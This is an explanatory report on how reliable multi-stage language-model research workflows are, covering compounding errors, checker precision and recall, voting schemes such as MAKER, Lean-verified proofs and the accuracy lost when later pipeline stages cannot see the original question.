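# Scaffolded language-model workflows for research and strategic analysis: how reliable they are and which error checks have been tested

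## What a scaffolded workflow is and how errors build up

A scaffolded workflow is a program that splits a research or analysis task into stages, gives a language model separate instructions for each stage, and combines the outputs into one result. Researchers and companies use these workflows for jobs too long or too varied for a single request, such as reviewing literature, forecasting an event, drafting a paper, or comparing business strategies. The code around the model, called the scaffold, controls what each request contains, where each output goes, and whether anything checks it along the way.

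A workflow might use six stages to answer whether melatonin helps night-shift workers sleep longer during the day. Planning breaks the question into smaller ones that separate model calls can answer, such as which trials exist, what doses they used and how much sleep changed. This step is called decomposition. Search collects the papers, and extraction pulls the figures from each one, including how many participants took their tablets. Analysis weighs the trials and combines them, writing turns the result into a report, and review compares the report with its source material.

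An interface is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Usually the next stage receives only that output, so the writing stage works from a table of extracted figures without the papers. A designer can counter this by re-grounding, which means giving a later stage the original question or source again. A designer can also add a checker, which is any step that tests another step's output. A gate is a checker at an interface that can stop or correct an output before the next stage uses it.

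Now suppose that a third of the participants in one trial stopped taking the tablets, and that this is mentioned deep in the trial's results. The extraction stage receives only the paragraph that a ranking program scored as most relevant, which doesn't include this fact, so it returns "adherence not mentioned". The analysis gives the trial full weight, and the report states that the trial gave no figures on adherence. The review stage compares the report with the table and finds that they agree. This is a silent failure, because the error caused no crash or warning.

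### Fixed pipelines and agents

In the melatonin example, the code fixes the order of the stages, but in other systems the model chooses it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, calls the first kind workflows and the second kind agents. A scaffolded workflow, as this report uses the term, can be either. A fixed pipeline is more predictable, and a programmer can put a gate between every two stages because the stages are known in advance. An agent suits questions where the number of steps can't be predicted. If the search found only two trials on shift workers, an agent might widen it to jet lag without being told to. That could be a sensible decision, or it could change the research question without the user noticing.

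This flexibility can improve results. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a research system in which a lead agent delegates to several subagents scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's internal evaluation. The guide still advises developers to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results, and says that autonomy brings higher costs and "the potential for compounding errors."

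### Origins in factored cognition

The idea is older than the models that now carry it out. In 2018 the research organisation Ought was already presenting factored cognition, which means breaking a hard piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer, and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves that work fast enough to answer at once. Each copy has 100 assistants of its own, and so on down. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree of short tasks could solve.

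Part of the attraction was that small steps might be easier to check than whole answers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought (2023) argued in *Iterated Decomposition* that training a model only on ratings of its final answers rewards answers that look good to the raters. This is most dangerous when nobody can grade the answer directly. The quality of a long-range forecast, for instance, depends on its assumptions and evidence, which a person can inspect if the system works through readable steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a later paper from Anthropic, lent this approach some support by finding that splitting questions produced steps that explained the model's answer more faithfully. A faithful step can still be wrong, but a reader who checks it is checking something that affected the answer.

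Iterated decomposition is a debugging routine in which a developer starts with the simplest split that could work, runs it on papers with known answers, checks the record of every model call to find the stage that failed, repairs that stage and runs everything again. Ought's research assistant, Elicit, started with two stages, in which a ranking program picked one paragraph and a model answered from it. Its answers about how well trial participants kept to their treatment were right 53% of the time. Four fifths of the errors were "not mentioned" answers about papers that did contain the information, and all 51 of these happened because the selection stage had given the model a paragraph without it. This is the silent failure in the melatonin example. When Reppert and colleagues supplied the right paragraphs themselves, the same answering stage reached 77%, so even perfect selection would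 have left almost a quarter of the answers wrong.

After repairs, accuracy rose to 70% on adherence, from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo in a trial (tested on only 20 trials), and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. These gains are large, but on the simpler question of whether a trial used a placebo at all, a short list of keywords such as "placebo" and "open-label" did almost as well as the full decomposition. The keywords were right in 94% of cases and the decomposition in 98%. On the harder task of describing the placebo, the keywords were right in only 10% of cases.

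*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google, 2022) describes a method in which the model itself breaks a problem into simpler subproblems, then solves them in order, with each answer added to the next prompt. On SCAN, a test that turns commands like "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, this raised accuracy from 16% to 99.7% on sequences longer than the examples in earlier training sets.

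### The arithmetic of chained steps

Suppose a workflow has ten steps, each right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent and nothing repairs them, the chance that all ten steps are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one result in five is wrong. If a check at each step repairs three quarters of the errors, the error rate per step drops from 2% to 0.5%, and the chance of a correct result rises to 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%.

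Some chains behave almost exactly like this. Zhou and colleagues also had a model join the last letters of the words in a list, building up the answer one word at a time. The model split the lists perfectly. Most of its errors came in the joining, where it dropped or doubled a letter, returning "dte" when it should have added a "w". A constant loss of 3% for every added word reproduces the results closely:

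| Words in the list | Measured accuracy | Accuracy predicted from a 3% loss per word |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94.0% | (starting point) |
| 6 | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| 12 | 74.0% | 73.7% |

The fit is this good because every step of the task is the same and a single error, which no later step can repair, makes the whole task fail. Research is less uniform, and the assumptions that errors are independent and that repair is dependable often do not hold there.

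Shared failures do harm when a checker fails together with the step it checks. Among the steps themselves, they make the chain more reliable, because ten steps that all fail on the same 2% of questions give a chain that is right 98% of the time, compared with 82% if they fail independently. Two checks that each find 75% of errors would together find 94% if their misses were unrelated, but only 75% if they missed the same errors. Language models often share training data and therefore mistakes, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, and a monitor built from a language model inherits the limitations of the agents it supervises. In an ensemble, several runs of one workflow vote on the answer. According to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, voting averages out random errors but may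 not correct a misreading that most runs share.

Errors also change form as they pass from one step to the next. In the melatonin example, a missed paragraph became an empty table cell, which became full weight in the analysis and then a sentence in the report. A checker that would have noticed the missed paragraph would find nothing wrong with the sentence, because it matches the table. Rabanser and colleagues describe the general case, in which all later agents accept one agent's invention as a premise. The final answer can also be wrong when every part is correct. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 measurement by Press and colleagues, which found that when a model had answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time.

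The all-or-nothing arithmetic also leaves out the size of an error. In a simple model from Cai and colleagues, the deviation at each step equals the previous deviation multiplied by a factor, plus any new error the step adds. A 1% deviation at the first step grows to about 5% by the tenth if the factor is 1.2, but shrinks to almost nothing if it is 0.8. The model shows why the same early error can ruin one analysis and vanish in another, though Cai and colleagues present it only as a way of thinking and have not measured the factor for any real workflow.

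### Recall, precision and false alarms

The 95% figure depends on a check that never damages correct work. Suppose instead that a checker examines 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and raises 113 alarms, of which 15 are true and 98 are false. Its recall, the share of real errors that it finds, is 75% (15 of 20). Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real errors, is only 13% (15 of 113). Precision can be this low even when the checker isn't bad. This one flags only a tenth of the correct outputs, but most of its alarms are false because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1.

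Having a person review the flagged outputs takes time, but having the workflow rewrite them all automatically can make the results less accurate. Suppose rewriting fixes all 15 real errors that were flagged but spoils one in five of the correct outputs flagged by mistake. About 20 new errors then replace the 15 old ones, and the error rate per step rises from 2% to about 2.5%. The ten-step chain then comes out right about 78% of the time, which is less often than with no check.

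Reppert and colleagues had a similar problem when they added a pruning stage that reviewed all the selected paragraphs together and dropped those it classified as unnecessary. Accuracy at naming the groups in a trial fell from 78% to 70%, and accuracy on adherence fell from 61% to 54%, while accuracy at naming the experiments rose from 55% to 60%. They found no way to make the selection more precise without losing much recall. They favoured recall because the answering stage handled surplus paragraphs fairly well but could not make up for missing ones.

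Measuring recall takes care because nobody knows how many errors a checker missed in ordinary material. Researchers therefore insert known mistakes, called planted errors, and count how many the checker finds.

### What a check draws on

Checks differ most in where their information comes from.

| Source of the check | In the melatonin example | What it can leave undetected |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own opinion | The model rereads its figures and rates its confidence | Any mistake the model does not recognise as one |
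| A second model | A different model grades the report | Mistakes that both models make |
| New evidence | A stage reopens each paper and looks for every figure | Trials that the search never found |
| Running code | A program recalculates the combined result | A formula that does not suit the question |
| Formal proof | A proof checker verifies a theorem behind the statistics | A theorem that does not state what the researcher meant |
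| A person | A sleep researcher reads the report beside the trials | Whatever the reader lacks the time or knowledge to examine |

Asking a model to assess its own work is the easiest check to run, but current evidence suggests it is a weak one. The Princeton University group behind the reliability study had agents rate their confidence after finishing each task. Its running record, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives the probability that an agent rated a successful task above a failed one. Across 15 agents, this probability ranged from 54% to 75%, where 50% is guessing. The most accurate agent, which got 80% of tasks right, scored 54%. Asking a second model to grade the output (a model judge) adds another opinion but no new evidence, and the judge may approve an answer simply because the prompt presents it as correct (sycophantic checking).

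Running code lets a workflow do calculations outside the language model. Cai and colleagues cite an arithmetic test with deliberately large numbers on which an older model, Codex, scored 23.1% when it reasoned in prose and 61.2% when it wrote a program for a computer to run. The computer multiplies correctly, but it will still run a program that solves the wrong problem. Similarly, a proof checker can determine whether a proof meets its formal specification, but not whether the specification captures an ambiguous question.

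### Accuracy and reliability

All the calculations above treat a step's accuracy as one fixed number, but a designer also needs to know whether the failures follow a pattern. If a step fails on the same identifiable tenth of questions every time, a gate could catch those questions. If it fails on a different tenth each time, repeated runs may help, but no one can tell in advance which output to distrust.

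Rabanser and colleagues call this second property reliability and divide it into four dimensions, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means behaving the same way when the same task runs again. Robustness means holding up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request. Predictability means that stated confidence tracks actual success. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that failures do limited harm.

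The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, supplied 26 simulated airline customer service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task scores (2*p* − 1)² for consistency of outcome on that task. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

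Over those 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily but reliability rose much less, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. In Princeton University's figures, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the agents, while overall reliability, an average that excludes safety, ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability range is narrow partly because of how reliability is measured. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for consistency of outcome, largely because it keeps failing the same tasks, and most models were already close to the maximum score for coping with broken tools and changed formats. The individual dimensions are more informative than the average. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and rephrasing a request lowered the success rate of many agents that had no trouble with a failed tool.

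The study itself had a silent failure. Its first formula for consistency gave a negative number whenever the five attempts disagreed, and the program turned negative numbers into zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. The problem went undetected until four outside readers spotted it. Correcting the figures did not change the main finding.

In *New Paper*, the essay that accompanied the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list reasons they might be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Even if reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, though they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last. High enough accuracy might also make the pattern of failures irrelevant. For unsupervised, high-stakes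 work, they put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy on whole tasks. If 99.9% were instead the accuracy of each step, an agent that took a hundred steps and corrected no errors would get only about 90% of its tasks right.

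## Puzzles and proofs: work in which every step can be checked

Even an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has no realistic chance of completing a million of them unless something corrects its errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow that corrects them and completed 1,048,575 steps without a mistake.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk doubles the length of the solution, so 10 disks take about a thousand moves and 20 just over a million. In earlier experiments, models that wrote out the whole solution themselves usually solved puzzles with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to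 zero.

### One call per move

The workflow, called MAKER, uses a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a short procedure. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that does not move the smallest disk. The call returns a move and the resulting position, which the code passes to the next call.

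The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. Without correction, a full run would have contained about a thousand errors. MAKER therefore samples each move several times and accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by a set number of votes, *k*.

Suppose a single call is right with probability *p*, and make the pessimistic assumption that all the wrong calls agree with each other. Let *r* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, the odds that a call is wrong. The right answer then wins the vote on one move with probability 1/(1 + *r*ᵏ), and the chance of getting all *s* moves right is

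P = 1 / (1 + *r*ᵏ)ˢ

If each call is right 99% of the time, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result 99 times less likely. With a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, so a task of a million moves succeeds only 34% of the time. With a lead of four, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, and the task succeeds 99% of the time.

For the 20-disk puzzle, the table shows the smallest lead for which the formula gives at least a 95% chance of a perfect run.

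| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed | Chance of a perfect run | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 99.9% | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 98.9% | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 97.6% | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 95.9% | 210 |

Each move takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) votes, where *k* is the required lead and *p* is the accuracy of each vote, so the number grows without limit as accuracy falls towards 50%. Below 50%, if the wrong votes agree, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Task length matters much less than accuracy. At 99% accuracy, a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

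Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which required at least 3.1 million calls. They chose the model by estimating what the whole run would cost with each candidate. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest estimated cost.

Voting becomes far more expensive when each call makes several moves. Two calls that each write out a thousand moves will rarely agree on all of them, so votes for the same answer hardly ever accumulate. At 99% accuracy per move, using thousand-move calls costs more than 10,000 times as much as using single-move calls, according to the formula.

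### Answers that signal confusion

The calculation assumes that errors on the same move are independent. If they were, then with an error rate of one in a thousand, the first two votes should both be wrong on only one or two moves in the run. The researchers found far more such moves when they allowed long answers and had a program repair bad formatting.

Instead of repairing answers, the final version discards any that are longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words) or in the wrong format, including those that lose or duplicate a disk, and asks again. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. In one of them, the model overlooked that the smallest disk was on top of the second smallest, so it found three legal moves when the procedure allowed for only one. It wrote "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think" and repeated the same reasoning until it reached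 the length limit. Repairing the format of an answer like this would remove a useful warning sign.

This filter can't catch a confident mistake. Move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle because some calls read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end. They moved disk 13 onto the peg as if disk 14 were on top, when the top disk was disk 2. The filter let these answers through because it checked that all 20 disks were present, but not that the move was legal. Some of these calls put disk 13 at the top of the peg and others put it at the bottom, so the code counted them as two different answers, which split the wrong vote. If most calls had made exactly the same mistake, voting would have selected it.

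### Why short, fresh contexts help

A MAKER call receives only the last move and the current position. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied models that are shown everything they have done so far. The models were given a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

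Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. They were also almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them when they did each task separately. But by turn 15, even the best model in this first test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers planted wrong totals among the earlier answers in the models' history and measured accuracy at turn 100. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the planted errors could not lower the score simply by carrying over. Accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors rose. Smaller models also did worse after a long history without errors. The largest models, with more than 200 billion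 parameters, were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history but got worse when the history contained mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that it happens because models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. They also reviewed annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks, and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a simulated household test. These figures are rough, because whether a step in such a task was a mistake is often a matter of opinion.

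Telling the models to recheck the total at every turn helped some of them at first, but the extra text soon filled their context, and others made new arithmetic errors while rechecking. Majority voting helped only slightly, probably because every vote was based on the same flawed history. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better.

Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Many leading models now reason at length, so the problem may matter less than it did for the other models in the study.

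A short context can leave out something the next step needs. Each step in the Towers of Hanoi needs only the current position and the last move, but in the melatonin example, the table of extracted figures left out the fact about participants who stopped taking their tablets. A research workflow would do better to remove the model's earlier conclusions from the context while keeping the original sources, which is one reason to re-ground later stages in those sources.

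### Proofs that a program checks

A mathematical proof is also a long chain of steps in which one error can ruin the result, but here a program can check every step. Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can verify. It accepts a proof only if each inference follows from its axioms or from results it has already accepted. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that a proof written for people skips obvious steps, while Lean requires every step, however trivial.

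An author can get around Lean's check in two ways, both easy to detect. One is to write "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean accept a statement without proof. The other is to add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. This is why Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* specifies that Claude's proof, which took about eleven days, contains no "sorry" placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

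The simplest workflow of this kind is a loop in which a model writes a proof, Lean accepts it or reports errors, and the model tries again. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that a more elaborate agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. The simple loop solved the same nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones. The agent's failures were easy to see because a failed search produces no accepted proof, whereas the melatonin workflow produced a plausible report even though it had failed.

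Lean also makes it possible to use a model that is usually wrong. If only 1% of attempts at a proof succeed, 300 independent attempts will include at least one success about 95% of the time, and Lean will identify it. Voting would be useless at that success rate, because the right answer wins a vote only if it is the most common one.

On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind published a much harder result, one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but some larger number systems lack this property. Among numbers of the form *a* + *b*√−5, for example, 6 equals 2 × 3 and also (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted what these groups look like on average.

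DeepMind's agents proved that, across the number systems built on the square root of a negative number, the class group has on average exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity. Mathematicians had settled the same question for third powers in 1971, but for fifth powers they had not even been able to show that the average was finite. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, two agent systems built on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work with one mathematician, Carlo Pagano. One of them, Cogentic, then translated the main theorems of the two resulting papers, which total 261 pages, into Lean without adding any axioms.

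### What Lean cannot check

Nine days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had published proofs of VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. Leslie Valiant proposed this conjecture in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Fast methods exist for calculating the determinant of a large table, but Valiant conjectured that no fast method for the permanent uses only additions and multiplications.

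Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) describes Claude's proof as a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI's proof takes a different route and has about 440,000 lines of Lean. Lean verified every inference in both, but as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out, Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one described in the paper. An assumption could be missing, or a definition could differ from the one mathematicians use.

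A person has to check this, but they only need to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, not all 73,000 lines. Small details in the statement and definitions matter a great deal. For example, if the definition of a calculation left out negative numbers, the theorem would be a much weaker one that mathematicians proved decades ago. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to calculate. Claude's theorem covers these systems too, so it needs a different formula for them, and a careful reader would also look for that formula in the Lean statement.

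Readers can make this comparison for the two VP ≠ VNP proofs because their code is public. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind published the Cohen–Lenstra papers before the Lean code, so readers will have to wait to make the comparison for that result.

Translating older proofs into Lean can also reveal errors that human readers missed. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that dozens of agents had spent 24 days translating the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up about 15,000 pages written by more than 100 mathematicians. According to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), the agents found a nearly 40-year-old gap in the proof.

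### What made these successes possible

Puzzles and proofs can both be split into steps small enough to get right. People decided how to split the puzzle, but the agents could search for a way to split the proofs, because Lean can confirm an intermediate result before anything else depends on it.

Both can also decide which outputs to keep with little compute, although only Lean's check is sound. MAKER's vote measures agreement, which is a good sign that an answer is correct only when single calls are usually right and their errors differ. This held for almost every move in the puzzle. When the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. Proof searches also need varied attempts, because repeating a failed approach gets no closer to a proof.

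One can fairly object that MAKER did not really solve the puzzle, because the prompt contained the procedure and a few lines of ordinary code could have carried it out at almost no cost. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), calls it "flawless execution of a known plan." Meyerson and colleagues say that they supplied the procedure on purpose, to separate carrying out a plan from finding one, and that models most often suggest this same procedure when they have to come up with their own. The researchers also knew the right answer to every move, so they could measure the model's accuracy in advance and calculate the lead they needed, which someone researching an open question usually can't do.

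In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had agents propose their own ways to split up the multiplication of two large numbers, and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and about 95% of those with six digits. This partly answers the objection, but long multiplication has a standard method that any model will have seen many times in training. The Cohen–Lenstra proof is better evidence that agents can find a plan as well as follow one, because nobody had a method for the fifth-power case before the work began.

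## A four-stage maths pipeline that loses the question

In the Towers of Hanoi, a short message could contain everything the next call needed, but this is true of few research questions. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a maths pipeline loses when its later stages receive a message instead of the question.

They ran each pipeline twice on the same problems. The first stage always read the problem. In one run, every later stage saw only the output of the stage before it. In the other, the researchers re-grounded the later stages by placing the original problem above their usual input. The model, the stages, their instructions and the limit on output length stayed the same. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy between the two runs:

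tax = accuracy with the problem visible − accuracy without it

The tests covered 21 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with large numbers, and MATH-500, a set of harder problems in subjects such as algebra and geometry. Each comparison used 200 problems.

### One problem in both versions

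The main pipeline had four stages. The first listed the numerical quantities and the question, the second wrote the expressions to compute, the third worked them out, and the fourth gave the answer in a fixed format. As an illustration, which does not come from the study, take this problem:

> On Monday a bakery sells 60 loaves. On Tuesday it sells 15 more than half that number. How many loaves does it sell over the two days?

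| Stage | Without the problem | With the problem visible |
|---|---|---|
| List | Monday: 60 loaves. Tuesday: 15 more. Find: total for both days. | Monday: 60 loaves. Tuesday: 15 more. Find: total for both days. |
| Set up | 60 + (60 + 15) | 60 + (60 ÷ 2 + 15) |
| Solve | 135 | 105 |
| Format | Answer: 135 | Answer: 105 |

The list leaves out "half that number", the phrase that relates the two days. The second stage isn't given the original problem, so it writes a reasonable sum from the list, and the third stage adds it up correctly. As in the melatonin example, a checker that compared each output with the previous one would find no error. When the second stage is also given the problem, the same incomplete list causes no error.

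### How much accuracy the pipelines lost

In the study's main set of tests, withholding the question from the later stages lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points. That largest drop was for Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, which solved 55.5% of the MATH-500 problems when the later stages were given the question and 15.0% when they were not. In a single call with instructions to reason step by step, it solved 79.5%.

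Most of the other models also lost accuracy. Of the 20 that ran the four-stage pipeline with the same output limit, 17 had an accuracy loss clearly above zero on MATH-500 and 16 did on GSM-Hard. The main set contained 118 comparisons across three pipelines. Of these, 70 remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and 54 after a stricter correction.

Re-grounding makes the prompts longer, and the extra length might have helped by itself. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced the words of the problem with blanks, keeping its layout and word count. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as the real problem did, but the three models' accuracy fell by 1.0, 0.5 and 1.0 points. They ran this test only on GSM-Hard, although the largest losses were on MATH-500. They also never gave the pipeline without the problem an equal number of extra tokens for more reasoning or a second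 attempt.

Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the loss. The researchers had predicted a recovery of at least 30%, but it was lower on all three models. Showing three quarters of the problem recovered between 15% and 40% of the loss. We would expect this pattern if a single missing relationship is usually enough to spoil an answer.

### Lists that drop relationships

A smaller experiment with three stages varied only the first stage's instruction. One version asked for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". The other also asked for "every relationship stated between them". Each version came in two forms, one requesting a list and the other ordinary prose. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in points was:

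| What the first stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, relationships and the question | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A list did little harm when it included the relationships. Prose probably helps because a model writing a sentence about two quantities tends to state how they are connected, even if the instruction doesn't ask for it. Across nine models, leaving out the request for relationships lowered scores by 6.3 points on average and using a list lowered them by 5.2, so gemma-3-12B is an extreme case.

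The simplest repair is therefore to have the first stage list the relationships in the problem. This reduced the accuracy loss for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. The fourth lost only 2 points with or without the list.

The phrase "numerical quantities" was part of the problem. Rewriting the three-stage pipeline without mathematical vocabulary cut the tax on MATH-500 by 11.5 to 35 points for each of the seven models that had one. A model that takes the phrase literally could leave out an equation or the description of a triangle. But the same rewording didn't help gemma-3-12B in a four-stage pipeline, where the tax was 45.0 points with the new wording and 35.5 with the old.

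The next stage's instruction matters too. In the four-stage pipeline, telling the second stage to "Output only the expression(s) to compute" raised the tax for 10 of 11 models on each benchmark, compared with letting it reason first. A stage that can reason first may notice that a list makes no sense, or guess the missing relationship. For most of the older models on MATH-500, the sender's instruction mattered more than the receiver's. The newer gemma-4-12B showed the opposite pattern: the receiver's instruction had an average effect of 14.3 points, and the sender's 1.3. Bu and colleagues had predicted that the pattern would stay the same across model generations.

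### Where to show the problem again

If only one stage can see the problem again, choosing an early one might help most because every later stage depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested this by building a pipeline whose first stage restated the problem in full and whose second stage reduced it to a list. They showed the problem again to either the second stage, which wrote the list, or the third, which had to work from it.

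Re-grounding the third stage gave better results on all seven models and both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 25.0 points from re-grounding every later stage. Re-grounding the second stage lowered MATH-500 accuracy on all seven models compared with no repair, by 0.5 to 7 points (2.5 for gemma-3-12B). The second stage had little to gain because it already had a full restatement of the question, and any gain could reach later stages only through the list it wrote.

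The researchers also tried to predict from the instructions alone which stages would need the problem. Their rule was that a stage told only to compute would lose accuracy without it, while a stage allowed to reason would not. They fixed their predictions in advance and tested them on two new pipelines. One pipeline used the same kind of list before two stages, one that could only write expressions and one that could reason. Re-grounding the reasoning stage helped more on all four models. On gemma-3-12B it added 46.0 points, compared with 9.0 for the other stage. Of the four predictions that could distinguish this rule from a simpler rival, three failed and the fourth could not be scored.

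One possible explanation is that the stage that does most of the mathematics most needs to see the original problem, regardless of its instructions. This hasn't been tested, but a designer can find out which stage needs the problem by giving it to one stage at a time and checking the results on problems with known answers.

Bu and colleagues originally registered the study's predictions for a program that would read a pipeline's prompts and choose which stages to re-ground. They never formally scored the seven main predictions about this program, and withdrew them a month after the experiments ended. Their results contradict five of the seven. They also didn't name the main set of tests until about a third of the result files existed. A 40-point loss is far too large for these choices to explain, but differences of five or six points deserve more caution.

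Another way to avoid losing the question is to have code take over once the model has read it. In the bakery example, one call could read the problem and write 60 + (60 ÷ 2 + 15), and a program could do the rest. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) uses this approach to process tables and databases. A model makes a plan from a fixed list of operations, and code checks that the operations fit together and runs them. The system succeeded on 44 of 50 tasks designed to cause confusion about how the data was organised, compared with 20 for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Claude Sonnet when each wrote the whole program. It can only do tasks that fit its list of operations, and its checks can't show whether a valid plan answers the question.

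### The single call usually wins

Re-grounding the four-stage pipeline brought it closer to a single call but rarely past it. Across 104 comparisons, the fully re-grounded version scored 12 points lower on average and won only 17 times. The newest models in the study followed the same pattern on MATH-500:

| Model | Four stages, without the problem | Four stages, with the problem | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
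| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

If anything, this comparison favours the pipeline, which uses four calls while the baseline uses one. A fairer baseline would be several single calls whose answers are combined by a vote. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine studies of systems in which several model calls communicate. The systems beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those they had no advantage over several independent attempts.

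*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) matched the resources more closely by giving a single call and a sequential pipeline the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before answering. The questions required linking several facts, and a separate model judged the answers. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call got 41.8% right on average and the pipeline 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 38.7%. The pipeline led only at 100 tokens, too few for either to reason usefully.

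They explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single call can see, and *M* a message written from *C*. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

A message can't contain more information about the answer than the material it came from, because anyone with that material could have written the message. This theorem describes the best possible reader, but real models can miss things in a long or confusing text. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single call still did better than the pipeline. With 70% replaced, the pipeline did better.

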